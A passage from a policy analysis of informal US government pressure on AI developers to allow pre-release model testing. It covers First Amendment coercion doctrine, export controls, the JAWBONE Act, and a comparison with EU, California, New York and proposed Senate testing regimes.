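| Regulatory authority | None of her own, though her department controls exports | His bureau decides the application |
| Perceived threat | Unlikely, unless the company has recent reason to fear the department | Very likely, especially if the company agrees the next day |
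| Adverse consequences | None mentioned | A stalled licence |

A court would probably call the email persuasion and the message coercion. But it could see the email differently if the scientist had sent it the day after Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told Congress about the "tools at our disposal", because the company might then reasonably have doubted that it was free to decline.

Bambauer would ask courts to consider the threat, the official's legal authority to justify it and their practical power to carry it out. Separating authority from power helps with AI because an official can have one without the other. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had doubtful authority to restrict access to Anthropic's models over the internet, but he had the power to take them offline that night.

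### Does testing burden speech at all?

Even the export official may not have violated the First Amendment, because *Vullo* prohibits threats meant to punish or suppress speech, and he wants to find out what a model can do. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in her *Vullo* concurrence that proving coercion does not automatically prove a First Amendment violation.

A developer could argue that the model itself is speech. In 2000, in a case about export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to model weights, which people don't read to exchange ideas. A model's answers have a better claim to protection, since people do read them, but letting CAISI test a copy does not stop the model from answering anyone else.

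The First Amendment argument is much stronger when officials want something besides access to a model. Officials who threatened a developer to make its model stop answering questions about vaccines would be suppressing what users could read. If they stalled a developer's licence because its chief executive had criticised them, they would be punishing speech, as Judge Rita Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. The National Security Agency's request to pause cryptography research could also raise a First Amendment claim if the agency used a threat to stop researchers from publishing. A developer objecting only to the test would probably need another legal argument.

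### Administrative law and the export exemption

The Administrative Procedure Act lets people ask a court to overturn unreasonable decisions by federal agencies, but generally only final ones. A decision is final when the agency has finished deciding and the result changes someone's legal rights or duties. In 2012, the Supreme Court let an Idaho couple challenge an order to restore wetland on their building plot because they faced mounting fines if they ignored it. A developer that ignores a request for testing faces no fine, so a court would probably find that the request is not a final decision, as courts have found with the Food and Drug Administration's warning letters.

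A developer might be able to use an exception that the federal appeals court in Washington applied in 2000, when it let power companies challenge a guidance document because the environmental regulator treated it as binding in practice. To make the same argument about the White House's review framework, the developer would have to show how officials used rules that the government has not published.

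An is-informed letter from the Commerce Department is a decision that clearly changes the developer's legal duties. But Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review and its usual requirements for public notice and comment. A developer therefore can't get ordinary judicial review of either a hint about exports, which is too informal, or the export order itself, which is exempt.

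Despite the exemption, a company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that an official plainly exceeded the statute. Courts rarely accept the second argument. Anthropic might have had a better chance than most with that argument in June, since using a model over the internet probably isn't an export, but judges are also reluctant to second-guess officials on national security.

### Conditions on a benefit

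Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government can't attach any condition it likes to a benefit, even one it may refuse outright. For example, a city may keep its hall closed, but it can't rent the hall only to people who promise not to criticise the mayor. The doctrine could apply to a developer that has no right to an export licence or a federal contract, but the developer must first identify a constitutional right that the condition makes it give up.

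A promise not to criticise CAISI would clearly involve free speech. If the developer had instead promised to give access to a model, it would probably have to rely on property rights. The Supreme Court treats trade secrets as property, and a model's weights could qualify. But in a 1984 case about pesticides, the Court held that a company had no claim over data it submitted in exchange for permission to sell its product if it knew the government might disclose the data. A developer that gave CAISI a model under published terms might also have no claim.

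The Supreme Court requires a condition on a building permit to have a real connection to the harm the project might cause and to be roughly proportionate to that harm. If judges applied this standard to AI, the government could probably require a test of the model a company wants to export. Requiring early access to all its future models in exchange for one licence would be much harder to defend. But courts have mostly confined the standard to land, and a company that signs without objecting may weaken its claim.

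### Records requests and Congress

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts classified information, trade secrets and many internal deliberations. It does not cover the president's closest advisers, and the 2018 export act separately protects licensing information. Even a successful request can take years, as it did for the FDIC's letters on cryptocurrency, and a phone call may leave no record to request.

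Congress can learn more, because the 2018 act does not let the Commerce Department withhold export information from the committees that oversee it, and committees can issue subpoenas. But a committee's majority has to want the answers, and members of the president's party may not. The four members who questioned Lutnick about the June order could not compel him to reply. A hearing can also make a threat more effective, as Kessler's testimony did.

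The department could answer many of these questions itself. Just Security suggested that the department publish guidance explaining what danger it saw in Anthropic's models, how a company could fix the problem, and whether other models might face the same restrictions. Such guidance would have given other developers a standard to meet without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

### Who would sue?

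The illustrative company loses a net $40 million by agreeing to testing. If it has a 60% chance of winning in court, a lawsuit has an expected value of $24 million, or $20 million after $4 million in legal fees. But if suing also raises by 2 percentage points the risk of an export restriction that would cost it $2 billion, the expected loss is $40 million, and the company does better not to sue. It would sue only if it thought the added risk was below one percentage point.

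This may be why Anthropic sued the Pentagon but not the Commerce Department. The Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic when it sued, so the company had less to lose. By contrast, in June it could still hope to get its models back by cooperating.

Small companies may find it even harder to sue. *Jawboning Little Tech*, by the venture capital firm a16z, argues that start-ups lack the money, staff time and Washington connections to resist officials. It also warns that officials could pressure companies to follow "voluntary" standards for training models, and that courts would be unlikely to review this closely. a16z invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in limiting AI regulation, but it is right that a lawsuit can take up a much larger share of a small company's time and money than of a large one's.

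Users have more freedom to sue because they depend less on official goodwill, but they need standing, which requires a concrete injury that the official caused and a court could remedy. In June, Legion LegalTech could point to an order that had cut off its Canadian staff. An OpenAI customer waiting for GPT-5.6 could point only to a reported request, and OpenAI might have delayed the release anyway. To get an order against further requests, the customer would also need evidence of likely future harm under *Murthy v. Missouri*, and the delay might end before a judge could rule.

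A competitor would have similar trouble. Suppose a hospital buys a model because the government has reviewed it, and a small developer that never saw the review framework loses the sale. Courts sometimes let companies challenge government favours to their rivals, but the developer would have to show that it lost the sale because of the review, and not because the hospital preferred the other model for other reasons.

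In his *Murthy* dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that officials might get away with coercion "carried out with enough sophistication". In AI testing, an official might manage this with little more than a phone call, if the company wants to stay on good terms with the government and its customers never learn about the call.

### The JAWBONE Act

The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Ron Wyden, would address some of these problems. It would let people sue federal agencies and officials for coercing broadcasters, online platforms or AI providers into changing what they publish, even if the attempt failed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* explains that courts often dismiss such cases after officials leave office, and that plaintiffs struggle to uncover private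 messages. Under the bill, plaintiffs could claim damages for past harm, and a judge could give them 30 days to gather evidence before ruling on a motion to dismiss. They would still have to show that the official caused their injury.

The bill would do little for a developer objecting to a test. For AI, it prohibits coercion meant to change a model's output to people or to limit who can interact with the model. An official could violate the bill by threatening to block a licence unless a model stopped producing output about a lawful subject, but would not violate it by making the same threat to get early access for CAISI. The bill also exempts lawful enforcement that does not violate the First Amendment, which might cover another is-informed letter.

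The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 18–10 on 16 September 2026. Its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, worried that it would stop useful safety requests, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). For example, she said an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium could be sued, because no federal law sets standards for AI. Cruz disagreed but promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI.

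Her concern is reasonable but probably overstated. The bill prohibits coercion but not requests, and an employee who explained the danger without making threats would have a good defence. However, the definition of coercion includes implying "the possibility" of unfavourable action, so a cautious employee might not ask. Clearly protecting safety warnings that don't threaten a penalty would help.

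### A public record of official requests

The bill's disclosure rules may matter more for testing than its right to sue. Agencies would have to report certain communications with AI providers, including phone calls, at least every 120 days. A public website would summarise these communications and identify any request to change content. Leaders of two congressional committees could see the full record. Companies could file complaints, which would go to those leaders and the agency's inspector general.

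These rules cover communications about what a model may say, including the policies on its output. The record might therefore include a request to test the filters on a model's answers but not a request to measure its hacking ability. Congress could fix this by extending the rules to requests for access to a model or for a delay in its release.

The exception for classified information is a bigger problem. Classified messages would not appear on the website or in the record that the committee leaders receive, so an official could keep a request out of both by making it in a classified meeting. The bill requires information to be "properly" classified and requires inspectors general to check every two years whether agencies are leaving out too much, but a company might release several new models between checks. NIST would write the standards for keeping the record, but its director has been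 running CAISI, so someone outside NIST should decide how CAISI records its requests.

Some secrecy is justified. If the website had reported in October that the NSA wanted a pause in cryptography research, foreign spies would have learned that the companies had found something worth stealing. But a routine request from CAISI to test a model reveals very little, since NIST has already announced which developers work with it. Congress could require officials to record the date of each request, who made it, what they wanted and whether they mentioned a penalty, and to keep the technical details separate. Classified entries could go to the intelligence committees within days and to the public once the danger has passed.

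Officials might respond by adding "this is voluntary" to every message. Under the bill, such a disclaimer counts as evidence against coercion, and a16z notes that the FBI already stressed in 2024 guidance that platforms may decline its requests. But a disclaimer is weak evidence if another official in the same department is threatening export controls, so a court or committee would need to read the entries together.

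Senator Eric Schmitt has instead proposed a bill that would remove a social media platform's legal protection for users' posts if the platform made content decisions because of government communications. That would give platforms a reason to refuse, but it would punish the company for giving in rather than the official who applied the pressure. The bill also exempts communications for legitimate national-security purposes, which is how officials would probably describe most of their requests to AI developers.

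A record like this would have been useful in June. Administration officials and a source close to Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of their calls before the export order. If each call had been logged and the company had been free to add corrections, Congress would have had better evidence than anonymous sources for judging between the two accounts.

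## What a statutory testing power would change

A public log of officials' requests would show what they had asked of a developer, but not whether the developer had to agree. A testing statute could make that clear. Several governments have passed or drafted laws on frontier models, but most of the laws in force do not require developers to hand over a model before release.

### Europe's power to evaluate models

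The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models that companies offer in the EU. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such risk. The developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. They do not have to give the European Commission a model to test before releasing it.

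Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company is obeying the Act, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the model's ordinary interface or other technical means. The demand must state its legal basis, its reasons, the deadline and the possible fine.

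The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and hear the company's answer before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change the amount. Article 93 also lets the Commission require a company to fix, restrict or withdraw a model. If the company offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding in a formal decision.

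The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its enforcement powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how it will use them. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, generally by the time of release, and in most cases to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply.

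The Commission negotiated for access to Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026 because its enforcement powers had not yet begun. On 1 June it confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic, PPC Land reports. It had obtained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber the month before. But people familiar with the Mythos talks told CNBC that Anthropic had said it needed the US government's permission, and that Washington generally opposed sharing the model with other governments. The terms of the agreement were unclear, and Lutnick's export order cut off foreign access to Mythos on 12 June.

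Article 92 might not have prevented this. If the Commission demanded a model that Lutnick had barred from export, Anthropic would have to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties. The company could also keep a model out of Europe, in which case the Act might not apply to it.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

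- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, including a summary of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury

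The law also protects whistleblowers. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has much the same structure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had voted to prohibit the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not include that ban.

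Neither law requires government testing before release. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. These checks rely mainly on documents and incident reports.

SB 53 can make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a large developer writes in its framework that CAISI will test every new model before release, and then skips a test, California can seek to penalize it for breaking that framework. The developer can avoid this by promising less, or by amending the framework and explaining why. The law gives cautious companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

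The lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws evidently wanted more than the laws provide. In September, they called on companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models, with independent verification, according to Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026).

### The blocked Senate bill

On 24 September 2026, Democratic senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that, under the bill, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board new models at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days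 to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. He told reporters that it "probably won't happen" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, the Republican Ted Cruz objected. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily.

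Cruz was working on a narrower bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Semafor. A draft by Senate negotiators would have let the government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the day of Cruz's objection, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

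Warner promised to keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so he would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Cruz will no longer chair the committee that handles such bills. But supporters will probably still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill. Josh Hawley is one likely Republican supporter. He called for mandatory testing in an article published on the day of the objection.

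The proposals have also become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were under discussion in early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Mandatory testing therefore has a better chance than it had in September, but the argument over state laws that divided Cruz and Warner could easily continue.

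### Six points of comparison

The Secure AI Act, a bill Warner introduced in July, shows in more detail how a federal right of access might work. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) analyses the bill's terms. The table compares them with the White House's voluntary review framework and the laws already in force in Europe and California.

| | White House framework | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Warner's July bill |
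|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models above a classified cyber threshold, if they take part | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties for large ones | Providers of models that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks |
| What triggers testing? | A planned release to trusted partners | Inadequate information or a suspected systemic risk | Nothing, since the state does no testing | A planned release |
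| What access is owed? | None by law | Access to the model, including source code if requested | Documents and incident reports | The weights and the software needed to run the model |
| How long is the review? | Up to 30 days | The Commission sets a period for access | No government review | Access begins at least 21 days before release |
| What is the penalty? | None in the order, though export controls remain available | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | At least $100,000 a day |
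| How can a company appeal? | It cannot enforce the order in court | It can answer the findings and go to the EU's court | It can defend itself when the state sues | It gets seven days' notice, but there is no process for disputing test results |

Warner's July bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a model for testing, but not to get approval before releasing it. The NSA would send the developer guidance, which the developer could ignore, and the developer would not have to wait for the tests to finish. Officials would have a stronger right to see the model than they have now, but less power over its release than Lutnick exercised in June.

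The fine might also be too small to secure that access. The illustrative company in the participation inequality loses a net $40 million by agreeing to testing. The minimum fine of $100,000 a day would take 400 days to reach that amount, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a 2025 bill by Hawley set a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which would reach $40 million in 40 days. If Congress passed a weak penalty, companies might still comply mainly because they feared export controls.

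### The case for a statute

A law could treat companies equally. Anyone can read a statute, including a start-up that officials would never have invited to a briefing. A legal duty would also cover companies that refuse voluntary testing. PPC Land quotes Craig McDonogh, the founder of an advisory firm, who argues that careful companies will join a voluntary review while less careful ones decline without consequences. The careful companies are then delayed while their competitors get to market first. A law would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies that sell in the same country.

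A statutory testing power could also give companies notice of what officials want. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight of new models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that CAISI already tests models, but no published standard sets out which findings lead to which restrictions. Developers could use such a standard to check and fix their models before launch.

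An appeal would matter most to a company that had done nothing wrong, such as a developer whose release was blocked because a new regulator misread a test. That developer could normally get ordinary court review, from which export orders are exempt. But Congress could exempt an AI regulator too, so a statute would not guarantee an appeal. Cruz's request for independent judges is a good reason to add a right of appeal to Warner's bill, but not to abandon the bill.

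The advocacy group ARI (2026) joined other organisations in urging the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards. They argue in their letter that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". This is a stronger argument for a right of access than for any particular safety standard, because officials need to see a model before they know what to require of it.

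### The case against a statute

Laws are slow to change. The Carnegie report describes a dilemma: acting early may entrench an ineffective policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Training thresholds are a good example, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk but not under SB 53, regardless of its hacking ability.

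The July bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, and a board would update the tests. This definition would stay useful for longer than a fixed number, but a developer could not apply it with much confidence until the board published the tests. Wu defended agency threats partly because early rules can lock in mistakes. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring access in the statute and leaving the tests to a regulator that can revise them.

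A statute could also entrench the largest developers. If complying cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 10%. Large companies also have the lawyers and lobbyists to influence the rules. The industry has objected to the auditing and data-sharing requirements in another bipartisan proposal, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. SB 53's revenue threshold protects small companies, but a small company can build a dangerous model. It would be safer to test that model and have the government pay for the testing.

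The shortage of expert officials is harder to fix. A regulator with two teams, each needing 45 days to test a model, could finish about 16 models a year. If five developers each released four models a year, the regulator would fall behind in its first year and have to rush the tests or delay the releases. PPC Land cites a similar warning from Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations that defining covered models too broadly would exhaust the few people able to do the work.

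Officials' lack of expertise could also make the rules stricter. Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model because it gives an attacker something new and restricting it because it has a dangerous ability. To apply the first standard, officials need to know what every other model can do. The second is easier to apply, so officials who lack time or skill will tend to prefer it, and it would cover many more models.

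These are good reasons to write a narrow law and give the regulator enough money, but weaker reasons to keep the present arrangement, since CAISI has the same shortage of staff and small companies are the least able to get a meeting at the White House.

### A regulator has more to threaten with

The FCC had statutory powers when it pressed the networks over family viewing, and so did bank examiners when they discouraged payday lending. In both cases, officials used those powers as leverage for something the law did not require.

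Europe's code of practice shows how this could happen in AI. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission has a fair reason, because it knows less about how those companies manage risk. But answering each request takes staff time, so a company might sign to avoid the extra requests even if it could comply with the Act without the code.

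An American regulator that controlled releases could put more pressure on developers. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day, and the regulator could find reasons to delay it by 30 days, which would cost the developer $300 million. An official who wanted an unrelated favour worth $15 million, such as free computing for another agency, would need to raise the risk of delay by only 5 percentage points. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would create this leverage at every launch. Warner's July bill would create much less, because the company could release its model without waiting for the NSA.

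Congress could limit the leverage by letting a developer go ahead if the regulator had not objected in writing within 45 days. The law could also require officials to consider only the test results, and separate the people who test models from those who impose penalties. None of this would help much if export controls stayed as they are, because a developer could pass every test the statute required and still receive a letter like Lutnick's the next day. Congress would also need to say when the Commerce Department may use export law against a model that the regulator has cleared.

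### One safeguard failure under both systems

Suppose a developer releases a model on Monday. On Thursday, outside researchers show the company and the government a jailbreak that makes the model write working attacks on hospital software. Nobody is known to have used the jailbreak. Government testers had the model for weeks before the launch and missed the flaw, which could happen under voluntary or statutory testing.

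Under the informal system, events could go much as they did for Anthropic in June. Officials call the company on Thursday and ask it to withdraw the model, without naming a standard it has failed. If the company hesitates, an is-informed letter can force the model offline that evening, and officials then decide when a new filter is good enough to bring it back.

The laws already passed would add little. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so the company would probably not have to report a jailbreak that nobody had misused. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, although the AI Office could still evaluate the model or demand a fix. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came closer to covering this case. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it had a 72-hour reporting deadline and four triggers, three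 of which required no harm.

A statute designed for this situation could require the company to report the flaw by Sunday morning, and the company would have less reason to hide it if the law protected prompt reports. The regulator would then test the jailbreak against a published standard. If the standard is whether attackers gain something new, and older public models can write the same attacks, the model would stay online while the company fixes the flaw. If the standard is only whether the model can write the attacks, the regulator could suspend it. Anthropic and the administration disagreed in June about which standard to apply, and there was no rule to settle it.

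Suppose the model fails. On Tuesday, the regulator publishes an order suspending the model's coding functions for up to 14 days. The order gives reasons but omits the details of the attack. Customers can still use the model for other work, and they know whom to blame or sue. The suspension ends automatically when the new filter passes the same test, so officials cannot prolong it to get computing power or early access to the next model.

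The informal system acted five days sooner, which could matter a great deal to a hospital if criminals already had the jailbreak. The statute would need an emergency power to suspend a model immediately, perhaps for 72 hours, while the regulator ran its tests. Officials could misuse that power too, but they would have to sign the order, and only a judge could extend it.
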